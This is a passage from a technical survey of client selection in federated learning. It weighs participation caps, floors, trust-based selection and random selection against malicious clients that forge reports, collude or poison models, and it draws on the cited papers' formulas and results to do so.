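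The limit of ten turns suits the populations that Oort was built for, which ranged from about 2,600 to 1.7 million clients in the tests, with 100 updates per round. With 100 clients and 20 places per round, the limit would apply to every client after about 55 rounds. The robustness tests used clients with randomly swapped labels, which raise their loss, and training was still faster than with random selection. A deliberate attacker could do more harm in its ten or so turns than these faulty clients.

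Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Criteria Client Selection and Scheduling with Fairness Guarantee for Federated Learning Service*, put a floor and a cap into one rule. The server divides the clients into groups that take turns, and calls one pass through all the groups a scheduling period. If $x_{kt}$ is 1 when client *k* takes part in round *t* and 0 otherwise, then in each period of *T* rounds

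$$1\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}x_{kt}\le x^*$$

The tests used 100 clients in groups of about ten, with the limit $x^*$ set to 3. Most clients took one turn per period, and the server gave extra turns to clients whose data would make up for classes that a group lacked. The server relied on each client to report how many examples it had in each class. An attacker that claims to hold scarce classes could therefore take three turns per period while an ordinary client takes one.

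Some newer schedulers define fairness without a fixed limit on how often each client takes part. Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Emulating Full Participation*, argue that equal participation wastes rounds on redundant data. They require only that clients with similar data take part about equally often, and they choose each round's clients so that the combined update resembles what all clients together would have produced. The server judges similarity from the updates that clients send. A client that sends unusual updates would have no similar clients to share turns with, and leaving it out would make the round look less representative. The server would therefore probably choose it often, so an attacker could gain the frequent participation that a cap is meant to prevent.

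*Conflict-Aware Client Selection for Multi-Server Federated Learning*, published in February 2026, treats fairness as a bonus in the reward from which a scheduling program learns. The reward is

$$r=-L-C+\alpha\tanh\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\delta+\epsilon}\right)$$

where *L* is latency, *C* is a penalty for two servers choosing the same client, and μ and δ are the mean and standard deviation of the number of rounds per client. The constant ε only prevents division by zero. The function tanh levels off near 1, so the bonus barely changes once participation is moderately even. Suppose that one of 100 clients takes part in every round and the others share the remaining 19 places equally. The tanh term is then still about 0.986. With the weight α = 100 used in the experiments, the program loses 1.4 points of reward for letting one client into every round, and it could win them back by cutting latency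 by about 1.4 seconds.

### Floors, and what they guarantee an attacker

Several fairness schedulers guarantee each client a minimum participation rate but set no maximum. One example is RBCS-F, which Huang, Lin and colleagues (2020) proposed in *An Efficiency-boosting Client Selection Scheme for Federated Learning with Fairness Guarantee*. It is designed to make rounds as short as possible while keeping every client's long-run average participation rate at or above β.

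The server cannot optimise over an endless run in advance, so it keeps a running tally of the turns that it owes each client. Huang and colleagues call this tally a virtual queue:

$$Z_{t+1,n}=\max(Z_{t,n}+\beta-x_{t,n},\,0)$$

Here $x_{t,n}$ is 1 if the server chooses client *n* in round *t* and 0 otherwise. Huang and colleagues simulated 40 clients with eight places per round and a floor of β = 0.15. A client's queue grew by 0.15 in each round in which the server ignored it and shrank by 0.85 when the server chose it. In each round, the server picks the set of available clients that minimises

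$$V\max_{n}\{x_{t,n}\,\bar\tau_{t,n}\}-\sum_{n}Z_{t,n}\,x_{t,n}$$

where $\bar\tau_{t,n}$ is an estimate of how long client *n* will take. The first term is the length of the round, set by its slowest member, and the second is the total of the debts that the server would start to repay. The weight *V* decides how much speed matters compared with those debts. The server estimates each client's time from its earlier rounds, its allotted bandwidth and the spare computing capacity that it reports. The estimate leans towards the optimistic side for clients with a short record, so that the server tries them.

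The floor holds for any value of *V*, but only in the long run. Suppose *V* is 20, one of the values Huang and colleagues tried, and admitting a group of eight slow clients would lengthen the round by six seconds. The server will admit them once their combined queues exceed those of the clients they replace by 120. If the replaced clients have queues near zero, each slow client's queue must reach about 15, which takes about 100 rounds without being selected.

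Colluding attackers might exploit this method. A round is only as fast as its slowest member, so once the server has accepted one slow client, adding seven equally slow ones takes no extra time. Eight colluders that were always slower than everyone else would build up large queues together, and the server would tend to admit all eight in the same round. Each would then need about six rounds to rebuild its queue before the server admitted them all again. They would fill every place in about 15% of rounds without forging any channel reports. This prediction follows only from the formula, as Huang and colleagues did not consider attackers.

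A floor by itself also guarantees places to attackers. With 100 clients, 20 places per round and a floor of 0.15, each of ten colluders takes part in at least 15% of rounds whatever it sends, and the server cannot exclude one without violating the floor. The floor limits the colluders' combined share only by reserving places for others. The 90 honest clients must get at least 13.5 places per round on average, which leaves up to 6.5 places, or 32.5% of the weight, for the colluders. A cap of 0.3 limits them to 15% of the weight. A floor alone would have to be about 0.19 to do the same, just below the maximum of 0.2.

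If a server's guaranteed minimums fill every place, they also act as caps, because no client can take more than its guaranteed share. Racic, Ma and colleagues suggest a similar approach for phone networks in *Exploiting and Defending Opportunistic Scheduling in Cellular Data Networks*. The base station guarantees each user a number of slots within a short window and schedules only the remaining slots freely. They expect this to remove most of an attacker's gain but reduce total throughput to some extent.

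Floors still help when an attacker pushes honest clients out of training by forging channel reports, because the displaced clients' queues grow until the server chooses them. A cap on the attacker also frees places, but it does not ensure that the displaced clients get them. Floors help less against jamming, because a client's queue in RBCS-F shrinks when the server chooses that client, even if jamming blocks the update.

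### Which inputs a client can manipulate

How well these rules would hold up against an attacker depends largely on where their inputs come from.

| Input | Who supplies it | How a dishonest client can exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds taken part in | The server's own record | Save up turns if the rule uses the average over the whole run |
| Age | The server's own record | Stay away to gain priority |
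| Current upload rate | The client, or the base station's measurements | Exaggerate the report |
| Upload rate relative to the client's average | The same, over many rounds | Lower the average on purpose |
| Time per round | The server's clock, partly predicted from the client's report | Be slow on purpose |
| Classes of data held | The client | Claim scarce classes |
| Loss | The client | Exaggerate it |
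| Similarity to other clients' updates | Calculated from the client's updates | Send unusual updates |

A client can influence the server's own participation counts only by staying away or returning under a new identity. It can influence the other inputs much more freely.

A relative rate also depends on honest reports, as the attacks on proportional fair scheduling in phone networks showed. *Impact of Channel State Misreporting on Multi-user Massive MIMO Scheduling Performance* (2018) points out that lying gains nothing under round robin, because it ignores channel reports. Racic and colleagues measured how long a liar's advantage lasts under proportional fair scheduling. Each time a lying phone wins a slot, its average rate rises, so it has to report an even better channel to win the next one. In a cell of 50 users, one attacker won 19 slots in a row on average before it needed to report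 a value above the highest the system allows. It then had to give up at least 2,000 slots before it could start again.

The averages limited the attacker as long as it stayed in one cell. The base station started a new average for every phone that arrived, so an attacker between two cells could switch back and forth and get a new average each time. This gave one attacker per cell between 64% and 88% of all slots, depending on how the base station chose the starting average. Racic and colleagues proposed that base stations agree on a suitable starting value when a phone moves. Federated learning with several servers would need a similar arrangement for participation counts, or a client could reach the cap with one server and continue with the next.

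A more recent attack lets a device keep its average low without moving. Barker, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *PRB Starvation at Slot Time via Rank Indicator Inflation*, simulated a 5G cell with four devices under proportional fair scheduling. The base station ranked each device by

$$s_i=\frac{\mathrm{SE}_i}{\bar R_i+\varepsilon}$$

where $\mathrm{SE}_i$ is the data rate that its current channel can support, $\bar R_i$ is a moving average of the data that it has actually received, and ε is a small constant. The attacker claimed that its channel could carry more parallel streams of data than it really could. The base station sent data in that way and the transmissions failed, so the attacker's average stayed near zero and its score stayed high. It won 94–95% of the slots. The honest devices' longest waits for a slot averaged about 50 milliseconds, compared with about 5 when every device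 was honest. The attack did not depend on a false channel quality, because in this model the numerator came from the true channel. Under round robin, the same device got exactly its 25%.

OF-MRTP averages a client's channel rate and ignores what the client delivers, so this attack would not work against it, but a simpler one would. A client with a steady true rate could report a tenth of that rate in nine rounds out of ten. Its average would then be 19% of the true rate, and when it reported truthfully in the tenth round, its relative rate would be about 5.3. Under the fading model that Ozfatura and colleagues used, an honest client far from the server has a relative rate that high in only about one round in 200. The false reports would not get the client past the cap or the age threshold, but they would let it choose the round in which it takes part, and ten colluders could choose the same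 round.

The server also has to decide what counts toward a client's cap. If it counts only the updates it uses, a client can occupy the channel with uploads it deliberately leaves unfinished and get no closer to the cap. If it counts every selection, an honest client whose uploads are jammed uses up its turns without contributing anything. Keeping both counts would solve this, one to limit a client's influence on the model and the other to limit the time it can waste.

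### Participation limits already in use

The largest deployed example of participation limits is in Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which uses them to protect privacy. Google trains Gboard's language models on users' phones with differential privacy, a method that adds noise so that the model reveals little about any one person. The more often a phone takes part, the more its data could show in the model. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) therefore tracks two numbers for each training run: the maximum number of times a client takes part (MaxP) and the minimum number of rounds between its turns (MinS). MaxP cannot be more than the number of rounds divided by MinS. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (2024) explains that the server has to add more noise to give the same privacy guarantee when the gap between turns is smaller.

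These limits are now routine. According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), Google requires differential privacy for all new Gboard language models trained with federated learning. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) reports more than thirty such models in use.

Gboard can limit participation much more tightly than the wireless schedulers because it has far more devices. The widest gap between a client's turns is roughly the number of clients divided by the number chosen per round. In one case from the 2023 keyboard work, the gap had to be smaller than 153 rounds. A phone that waited almost that long between turns could take part about 20 times in a run of 3,000 rounds, or in less than 1% of them. With 100 clients and 20 chosen per round, the widest gap is five rounds, and every client takes part in 20% of rounds. A cap therefore protects much better across a country's phones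 than in a small single-cell population.

Limits designed for privacy can also leave enforcement to the client. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) describes a version in which each client remembers the last round in which it took part and waits at least *b* rounds before taking part again. This is reasonable for privacy, because a client that ignores the rule mainly exposes its own data. An attacker can simply ignore the rule, however, so to use such a limit for defence, the server would have to keep the record itself.

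Google's newer system moves in that direction. According to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026), the old system let a phone contribute only once in a set period, such as 144 hours, and Google had to tune that period to changes in how many phones were available over the day. The new system collects all the uploads before training starts. The server can then schedule devices to take part equally often across the whole run, with the widest gap between turns that the number of uploads allows. Google made the change to improve the balance between privacy and accuracy, but it would also prevent colluders from saving up turns or choosing their rounds.

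Differential privacy does more than limit participation, and it comes closer than any of the schedulers to a formal guarantee against a malicious client. It ensures that adding or removing one person's data multiplies the probability of any outcome, such as a model containing an attacker's backdoor, by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a tiny chance of failure. This holds only if the attacker cannot evade the limits on its participation and on the size of its updates. *Federated Learning in Practice* reports values of ε between 0.994 and 13.69 for the keyboard models. At the lowest value the factor is about 2.7, so an outcome with a 1% chance without the attacker has at most a 2.7% chance with it. At the highest value the factor is almost 900,000, too large to give any useful protection. The values of ε also add up when clients collude, so ten colluders raise the factor from 2.7 to about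 20,000 even for the best-protected model.

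## The case for preferring clients that have earned trust

Suppose 100 clients compete for 20 places per round and none may take part in more than 20% of rounds. The server then has to give every client its full share, including clients whose updates it has rejected many times. Supporters of trust-based selection think this wastes places. A server that checks updates learns something about a client each time it chooses one, and they think it should use that record to choose clients for later rounds.

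Wan, Hu and colleagues (2022) support the case with a small experiment in *Shielding Federated Learning*. They simulated 50 clients, 15 of them malicious, and a server that chose ten clients per round. When the server chose at random and discarded every malicious update before averaging, training was slower and the final model was about 5% less accurate than when it chose only honest clients. On average, three of the ten randomly chosen clients were malicious, which left seven useful updates.

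The server in this test knew which clients were malicious, so the gap is roughly the most that better selection could add to perfect filtering. A server could also close the gap by drawing 14 or 15 clients and discarding the bad updates, but a wireless server often cannot schedule the extra uploads.

### Choosing clients as a bandit problem

Wan and colleagues' method, MAB-RFL, treats client selection as a multi-armed bandit problem. The problem is named after a gambler facing a slot machine with several arms, each of which pays out at its own unknown rate. The gambler has to balance trying new arms against playing the best one found so far. In MAB-RFL, each client is an arm, and selecting it yields a reward when its update passes the server's tests.

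The server keeps two counts for each client *k*, both starting at 1. It adds one to $B_k$ whenever it accepts the client's update and one to $M_k$ whenever it rejects the update. In each round it draws a random number for every client,

$$p_k\sim\mathrm{Beta}(B_k,M_k)$$

and selects the client with probability $p_k$. A Beta distribution produces numbers between 0 and 1 whose average here is $B_k/(B_k+M_k)$, and the numbers vary less as the counts grow. A new client therefore has a 50% chance of selection on average. After ten acceptances and no rejections the chance is 92%, and after ten rejections and no acceptances it is 8%.

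No client's chance of being selected ever reaches zero, so the server keeps testing clients it distrusts. Over 100 rounds, the server would select a client about 95 times if it accepted all of that client's updates, and about a dozen times if it rejected them all.

Because the server decides on each client separately, it doesn't need to know how many are honest. However, the number of clients per round is not fixed. With 35 honest clients out of 50, the server would select about 33 of them in every round. A wireless server with room for only ten clients would have to rank them by their draws and take the ten highest, which can let a few clients dominate.

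### How the server judges an update

The record's reliability depends on the tests behind it, and MAB-RFL uses two. The first targets colluders who send nearly identical updates. Honest updates point in different directions even when clients hold similar data, and they become less alike as the model improves. The server links any two updates whose cosine similarity, a measure of how closely their directions agree, exceeds a threshold that falls during training. It then rejects the largest linked group.

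The second test checks for outliers. The server combines each client's update with its earlier ones, giving the earlier ones less weight, to smooth out chance variation. It scales the results to a standard length, reduces them to their main features and sorts them into two clusters. If the clusters point in clearly different directions, the server rejects the smaller one. This test assumes that most of the remaining clients are honest.

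The server gives all accepted updates equal weight, so a client cannot gain influence by overstating how much data it has. However, the length of the model's step is the average length of the accepted updates, so an attacker that passes both tests with a very long update can still make the step too long.

Wan and colleagues also built an attack against their own first test. Half of the attackers send one harmful update, and the other half copy the update of an honest client. The copies form the largest group, so the server rejects them together with the honest client's update, and the harmful updates pass. The server also records a rejection against the honest client.

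With 24 of 50 clients malicious, MAB-RFL reached 68–74% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs under this and two other attacks, compared with 76% without attackers. Taking the median of the updates gave 10%, no better than guessing, under two of the three attacks. One of these was "a little is enough", in which colluders estimate the average and spread of the honest updates and all send the same update, shifted slightly from that average. These results come from using the tests and the selection rule together, so they do not show how much the selection rule contributed.

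### Giving weight to recent behaviour

MAB-RFL counts an old acceptance as much as a new one, so an attacker could behave well for a long time and then attack while its record still looked good. An overlapping team addressed this with a new selection rule. Wan, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, keep a second pair of counts that covers only the last ten rounds in which the server selected the client. With O for the overall record and R for the recent one, the rule is

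$$p_k\sim\begin{cases}\mathrm{Beta}(1+B_k^O,\,1+M_k^O) & \text{if the overall acceptance rate is lower}\\ \mathrm{Beta}(1+B_k^R,\,1+M_k^R) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The server therefore uses whichever record is worse. A client can't clear a bad recent record by staying away, because the ten rounds counted are ones in which it took part. The table gives the average chance of selection under each formula.

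| Client's history | MAB-RFL | Four-pronged defence |
|---|---|---|
| 60 acceptances | 98% | 92% |
| 60 acceptances, then 5 rejections | 91% | 50% |
| 60 acceptances, then 10 rejections | 85% | 8% |
| 60 rejections, then 10 acceptances | 15% | 15% |
| 1 rejection in every 10 rounds, over 70 rounds | 89% | 83% |

The new rule reacts much faster to a client that turns malicious, but under either rule a client caught only once in ten rounds keeps most of its chance of being selected.

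The other three parts of the defence reject updates that are too similar, reject outliers, and correct small distortions in the updates that remain. When Wan and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10 with 30% attackers, removing the selection rule lowered accuracy by between 0.57 and 3.37 percentage points, depending on the attack. The other three parts therefore provided most of the protection. However, the tests did not include attackers that behave well at first and attack later, which is the case the team designed the rule to handle.

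### Trust and the radio link in one decision

A wireless server also has to consider how well it can receive each client's signal. *Risk-Aware Accelerated Wireless Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Clients* (Ads, ElSawy and Hassanein, 2024) combines this with trust. Each client has a trust score between 0 and 1 that reflects its data quality, computing ability and security, such as whether its software is up to date. The server excludes clients that score 0.3 or less as malicious, treats those that score 0.9 or more as fully trusted, and calls the rest risky.

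The server uses a client's update only if its signal also exceeds the noise and interference by a set margin. The margin starts at 10 decibels and falls to zero in small steps, so clients with strong signals dominate the early rounds and more distant ones join later. The starting margin allows uploads about 3.5 times as fast as at the end. The server admits risky clients until the model's accuracy on the server's own test set starts to fall, then uses only fully trusted ones. Using risky clients early makes sense because later rounds can repair some of the damage.

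Ads and colleagues simulated up to 30 devices per base station learning to recognise handwritten digits. Their scheme ended with a lower loss than either a server that admitted risky clients throughout or one that never admitted them, and its advantage grew as the clients became less trustworthy. They report only loss curves. Their scoring formula implies that only 27% of clients were fully trusted in the least trustworthy network, which probably explains why the server that used only those clients learned slowly.

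The simulation drew trust scores at random, so it did not test whether a server can learn which clients to trust. The risky clients also altered their models only slightly. For example, one with a trust score of 0.5 made every number in its model 5% larger. A deliberate attacker with an up-to-date phone might score above 0.9.

An attacker could also exploit the scheme's correction for distance. The server divides each update by the probability that a client at that distance would get through, so a client expected to succeed in one round out of ten counts ten times as much when it does. The calculation assumes that all clients transmit at the same power, so a distant attacker that used more power would get through more often and keep the extra weight.

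### Reputation systems from 2025 and 2026

Recent systems keep a continuous reputation score and often use it to set the weight of a client's update as well as its chance of selection. Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025), in *FLARE*, combine three measures:

- how closely the direction of a client's update matches its own earlier ones
- how far the update lies from the others in the round
- how regularly the client takes part and responds

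A client's trust score starts at 0.5, rises by 0.05 after a good round and falls by 0.15 after a bad one. The server excludes clients that score below half of a moving threshold and reduces the weight of those that score between that level and the threshold.

With 100 clients and ten places per round, FLARE kept 92.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when 5% of clients sent random noise, and 85.1% when 30% did. Without the gradual reduction in weight, accuracy with 30% of clients sending noise was 76.7%. FLARE handled the "a little is enough" attack much less well. Younesi and colleagues used a version in which attackers draw their updates from the estimated distribution of honest ones, so colluders need not send identical copies. They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of attackers caught with the share of accusations that are correct and has a maximum of 1. FLARE scored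 0.86 on handwritten digits but only 0.29 on CIFAR-10 and 0.23 on photographs of house numbers.

In *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*, Bouchiha and Blanc (2026) raise a client's reputation when the server's filter keeps its update and lower it when the filter rejects it. The server first blends each update with its nearest neighbours, giving reputable neighbours more weight, and then keeps the 13 of 20 that agree best. When six of the 20 clients were planting a backdoor, honest clients ended with an average reputation of about 0.8 and attackers with less than 0.1. A rival system that scores clients by how much they improve accuracy left attackers at about 0.4 when clients held non-identical data, because a backdoor hardly changes accuracy. Bouchiha and Blanc calculated these reputations from each filter's measured error rates, so the scores mostly reflect how good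 the filters were.

The third system, which Che, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Secure-CHG*, changes its method during training. All updates shrink as a model nears its final state, and harmful ones become harder to pick out. The server therefore filters outliers early and later relies on a contribution score, which estimates how much each client's update helps the model. The score uses the loss each client reports, on the reasoning that poisoned data conflict with the main task and stay hard to learn.

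Che and colleagues tested ten clients, two of which relabelled dogs as cats. The attack succeeded 47.1% of the time without a defence and 18.8% with the full system. Nothing in the method stops an attacker from claiming a low loss, so honest reporting matters.

### Slow learning at the start

A server with no records has to choose almost at random, so trust-based selection offers little protection in the early rounds. The first trust scores may also be wrong. If the server draws ten of 50 clients at random and 15 of the 50 are malicious, at least half of those drawn are malicious in about one round in eight. A filter that relies on an honest majority may then reject the honest updates and lower the trust scores of the clients that sent them.

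The four-pronged defence deals with this by letting all clients take part in the first ten rounds. This gives the server ten observations of each client and avoids unlucky draws as long as most clients are honest. On a wireless network with 100 clients and 20 places per round, collecting as many observations would take 50 rounds. Each round would also include only a small group of clients, which brings back the risk of unlucky draws. Bouchiha and Blanc instead phase in the influence of reputation, so that early mistakes count for less.

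### Building trust in order to abuse it

An attacker can also follow the rules until it has a good record, and then attack. Proponents of trust-based selection reply that this takes time, during which the attacker has to help train the model. They add that a good system withdraws trust faster than it grants it. FLARE's penalty for a bad round, for example, is three times its reward for a good one.

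This ratio still allows regular attacks. Under FLARE's reward and penalty alone, a client that attacks in one round out of four and gets caught every time keeps a steady reputation. Younesi and colleagues tested attackers that misbehaved in 30% of rounds, just above this 25% limit. A client with the maximum score of 1 could also attack in five rounds in a row before falling to 0.25, where the base threshold would exclude it, although its weight would shrink as its score fell.

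A more basic difficulty is that a client's record comes from the same tests that judge its updates. When the tests catch a harmful update, the server can discard it without consulting the record, so the record protects the model mainly by keeping known attackers out of later rounds. It does little against an attacker that the tests never catch, because that client's record stays clean.

Trust can even help such an attacker. Ten colluders that patiently built perfect records could all be selected in the same round of 20 clients. The filter would then have no honest majority to rely on and might reject honest clients and damage their records.

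Bouchiha and Blanc tested whether waiting helps attackers by starting a backdoor attack immediately, after 30 rounds or after 60. Its success rate stayed at about 10% in all three cases, which is what guessing among ten classes would give. However, an ordinary filter without reputation did equally well. All 20 clients took part in every round, so a good record could not get an attacker selected more often.

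Delaying the attack raised the share of honest updates that the system wrongly rejected from zero to 13%. Bouchiha and Blanc suggest that this happened because the attackers had more time to blend in. A simpler explanation is that the filter discards some honest updates even when nobody is attacking, and a later attack leaves more rounds in which this can happen.

Che and colleagues describe an attacker that stays dormant until it has built up trust, but they did not simulate one. Their server updates trust by keeping 90% of the old value and adding 10% of the latest contribution, then sets the weight of client *k* as

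$$w_k=c_k+\lambda\,(T_k-\bar T)$$

where $c_k$ is the client's contribution in this round, $T_k$ its trust, $\bar T$ the average trust and λ a constant. A client that stops contributing needs about seven rounds to lose half its trust. Unless the server excludes it separately, the formula gives it a positive weight for as long as its trust stays above average.

### Contribution scores that a client can deceive

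Earning trust may not require useful work at all. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *ACE*, showed that a client with poor data can get a high contribution score by predicting what the other clients will collectively do. Servers often score a client by how closely its update resembles the combined one, or by how accurate its model is. The attacker therefore estimates the next combined update from the previous ones,

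$$\hat g_t=g_{t-1}+H_t\,(w_t-w_{t-1})$$

and sends the estimate as its own. Here $g_{t-1}$ is the last combined update, $w_t$ and $w_{t-1}$ are the two latest models, and $H_t$ describes how updates change as the model moves. The attacker approximates the last term from a few stored models. When the estimate looks unreliable, it sends the previous combined update with a little noise.

Xu and colleagues tested the attack on five scoring methods with ten clients, using the lowest-scoring client as the attacker. In one case, the attack raised it to second place. Five detection methods each found the attacker at most 3.3% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. They did so poorly because the fake update resembled the consensus.

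The attacker in this work wants a larger share of the rewards, and the model's accuracy hardly changed. A malicious client could use the same kind of fake updates to build a reputation before poisoning the model. It would contribute little to the model while earning trust, which weakens the argument that patient attackers have to help first. In one test, producing the fake update took 0.004 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for real training. On a wireless network the client would therefore look fast, and many schedulers would also favour it for its speed.

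In Secure-CHG's own tests, the two attackers collected high scores in the early rounds when the server relied on contribution scores alone. The attack succeeded 67.3% of the time, more often than with no defence. Adding the early filter reduced this to 18.8%. These attackers had not set out to inflate their scores, so a client using ACE might do even better.

### When a few trusted clients dominate

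Preferring trusted clients can produce the concentration that caps are meant to prevent, even if every client is honest. Suppose that a server selects one client per round, the one with the highest random draw under MAB-RFL, and has never rejected an update. A client with *n* accepted updates then draws from Beta(*n*+1, 1), which is the same as taking the highest of *n*+1 uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. Its chance of selection is therefore proportional to *n*+1. A client with nine accepted updates is ten times as likely to be selected next as one that the server has never chosen, and each further accepted update increases its chance again.

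The effect is weaker with 20 places per round, because no client can win two places in the same round, but early winners still keep an advantage. In a wireless network, the early winners may simply be the clients closest to the server, or clients that forged their channel reports at the start.

FLARE's reputation score has a similar loop, since it rewards clients for taking part regularly and the server decides who takes part. The score also drops when a client's response times are irregular, so an honest client would lose reputation if its signal faded or an attacker jammed it.

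Strict standards also concentrate influence in fewer clients. If only 27 of 100 clients qualify for the 20 places in each round, as the proportion in Ads and colleagues' least trustworthy network would imply, each qualified client takes part in 74% of rounds. Ads and colleagues found that narrowing the group improved their model, probably because the remaining clients held examples of the same digits as the excluded clients. When some classes are rare, dropping most clients could remove a class from training.

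A participation cap would fix part of this. If the server selects 20 of 100 clients each round and no client can join more than 30% of rounds, at least 67 clients have to take part over time, and a patient attacker gains less from a perfect record. Colluders could still enter the same round.

The cap can conflict with the purpose of trust, however. If the server wants to exclude *m* of *K* clients and still fill *N* places, the cap has to be at least

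$$f\ge\frac{N}{K-m}$$

Excluding ten of 100 clients requires a cap of at least 0.22, and excluding 30 requires 0.29. With only 27 qualified clients, a cap of 0.3 would fill eight of the 20 places, and the server would have to leave the rest empty or lower the qualifying standard. A participation floor would rule out excluding any client.

These limits suggest using trust to exclude the worst clients but not to rank the rest. Younesi and colleagues do this in their experiments, where the server draws at random from all clients above a minimum reputation. If 70 of 100 clients qualified and ten of those 70 were patient colluders, a random draw of 20 would include about three colluders on average, and the colluders could not choose which round they joined. None of the six selection schemes described here adds a participation cap, so their experiments do not show how well a cap would work with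 this approach.

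## The case for random selection in larger rounds

Random selection can also defend against attackers without trust records. In each round, the server picks clients uniformly at random, choosing enough that attackers almost never make up half of them, and relies on robust aggregation to handle the attackers it does select.

Random selection uses none of the inputs that clients can manipulate, so an attacker cannot improve its chance of being drawn by forging a channel report, exaggerating its loss or behaving well in earlier rounds. The server is also as well protected in the first round as in the last. However, random selection does not keep attackers out. If ten of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws 20 per round, about 90% of rounds include at least one of them, so the aggregation rule has to handle malicious updates in almost every round.

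The remaining danger is that a random round may contain more malicious clients than honest ones. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) avoids this by having every client take part in every round when comparing eight such rules. A wireless server can rarely include every client, so it needs to know how large a random round must be to make a malicious majority unlikely.

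### How often attackers fill half of a round

Suppose that *m* of *K* clients are malicious and the server draws *N* clients. The chance that at least half of those drawn are malicious is

$$P=\sum_{i\ge N/2}\binom{m}{i}\binom{K-m}{N-i}\Big/\binom{K}{N}$$

Each term is the number of ways to draw *i* malicious and *N* − *i* honest clients, divided by the number of possible draws. Over *T* rounds, the chance of at least one round with a malicious majority is $1-(1-P)^T$. The table gives both probabilities for 100 clients.

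| Malicious clients | Clients per round | Chance in one round | Chance at least once in 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.07% | 49% |
| 10 | 15 | 0.00013% | 0.13% |
| 10 | 20 | 1 in 94 million | 0.001% |
| 20 | 10 | 2.5% | almost certain |
| 20 | 20 | 0.06% | 48% |
| 20 | 30 | 0.0004% | 0.4% |

With ten attackers, increasing the round size from ten to 20 clients reduces the chance that attackers ever fill half of a round from even to negligible, because all ten would have to be drawn together. With 20 attackers, a round of 20 is about as risky as a round of ten is with ten attackers. Adding even one client can help. A round of 11 is about ten times safer than a round of ten, because attackers need six places instead of five to fill at least half of it.

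Some aggregation rules fail well before attackers make up half of a round. Krum's guarantee typically requires at least 2*f* + 3 updates when *f* of them are malicious (Maric and Abbas, 2026, *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*), so a round of ten tolerates at most three attackers. If 10 of 100 clients are attackers, random selection puts four or more in about 0.8% of such rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, the guarantee will almost certainly fail in at least one.

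A longer training run is more likely to include a round with a large share of malicious clients. *FedVal* (Valadi, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) considers rounds of 30 clients drawn from a population in which 10% are malicious. The chance that at least 12 of the 30 are malicious is about one in 65,000 in any one round, but about 32% over 25,000 rounds. The paper concludes that a defence has to tolerate a much larger share of attackers in a round than the population contains.

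### A rule for the size of a round

In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) worked out how large a random round has to be and how much error remains when it is large enough. They studied FedRo, which replaces the average in federated averaging with a robust rule.

Their definition of robustness compares the output of the rule with the average that the server would compute if it knew who was honest. Let the server receive *N* updates $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_N$, and let *b* be the number of malicious updates that the rule should tolerate, fewer than half of *N*. A rule *A* is robust with constant κ if, for every group *S* of *N* − *b* updates with average $\bar\Delta_S$,

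$$\left\|A(\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_N)-\bar\Delta_S\right\|^2\le\frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\left\|\Delta_i-\bar\Delta_S\right\|^2$$

The condition covers every group because the server does not know which group is honest. The right-hand side measures how much the updates in the group differ, so the output can deviate from the honest average only in proportion to the disagreement among honest clients. Plain averaging does not satisfy the condition for any κ. The best possible κ is roughly proportional to *b*/*N*, and the trimmed mean achieves it.

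The definition guarantees nothing in a round with more than *b* attackers. If the server draws a single client per round, for example, training is safe only if every client drawn is honest. With 10% of clients malicious, the chance of drawing only honest clients over 100 rounds is about one in 38,000.

To find a safe size, Allouah and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are:

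$$D(\alpha,\beta)=\alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{\beta}+(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\beta}$$

Here β is the malicious share of the whole population and α is the share in one round. The chance that a random round of *N* clients has a malicious share of α or more, when α is above β, is at most $e^{-N D(\alpha,\beta)}$. Multiplying this by the number of rounds *T* gives an upper limit on the chance that it ever happens. Setting that limit to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the required probability of a safe run, and solving for *N* gives the condition

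$$N\ge\frac{1}{D(b/N,\beta)}\ln\frac{T}{1-p}$$

If β is 10% and the rule can tolerate almost half the round being malicious, *D* is about 0.51, and each extra client reduces the bound by 40%. Training for ten times as many rounds requires only four or five more clients per round. As the malicious share approaches half, *D* shrinks towards zero and the required round size grows quickly.

The condition has *N* on both sides, since *b* depends on it, so Allouah and colleagues also derive a size above which a suitable *b* always exists:

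$$N_{\text{safe}}=\left\lceil\frac{\ln\big(4T/(1-p)\big)}{D(1/2,\beta)}\right\rceil+2$$

For 1,000 rounds and a 99% chance of a safe run, the formula gives 28 clients per round if 10% of the population is malicious, 60 if 20% is, 150 if 30% is and 634 if 40% is. These numbers do not depend on the size of the population unless they exceed it, in which case the server uses every client. A phone keyboard with millions of users could easily draw 150 clients per round, but a cell with 100 clients and room for only 20 per round could not draw the 28 needed when 10% are malicious.

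The formula, however, gives a larger round than necessary. The exact count of possible draws in the table shows that 15 of 100 clients would be enough with ten attackers. Allouah and colleagues prove that the formula is wrong by at most a constant factor, so a round much smaller than $N_{\text{safe}}$ will fail too often.

### The error that remains

Even when no round has more than *b* attackers, they still do some harm. Allouah and colleagues measure it by the average squared length of the gradient, which is the direction in which the model's error rises fastest. A gradient of zero means that no small change to the model would reduce the error. As training goes on, the other terms in their bound vanish and leave one of order

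$$\frac{b}{N}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{E}+\zeta^2\right)$$

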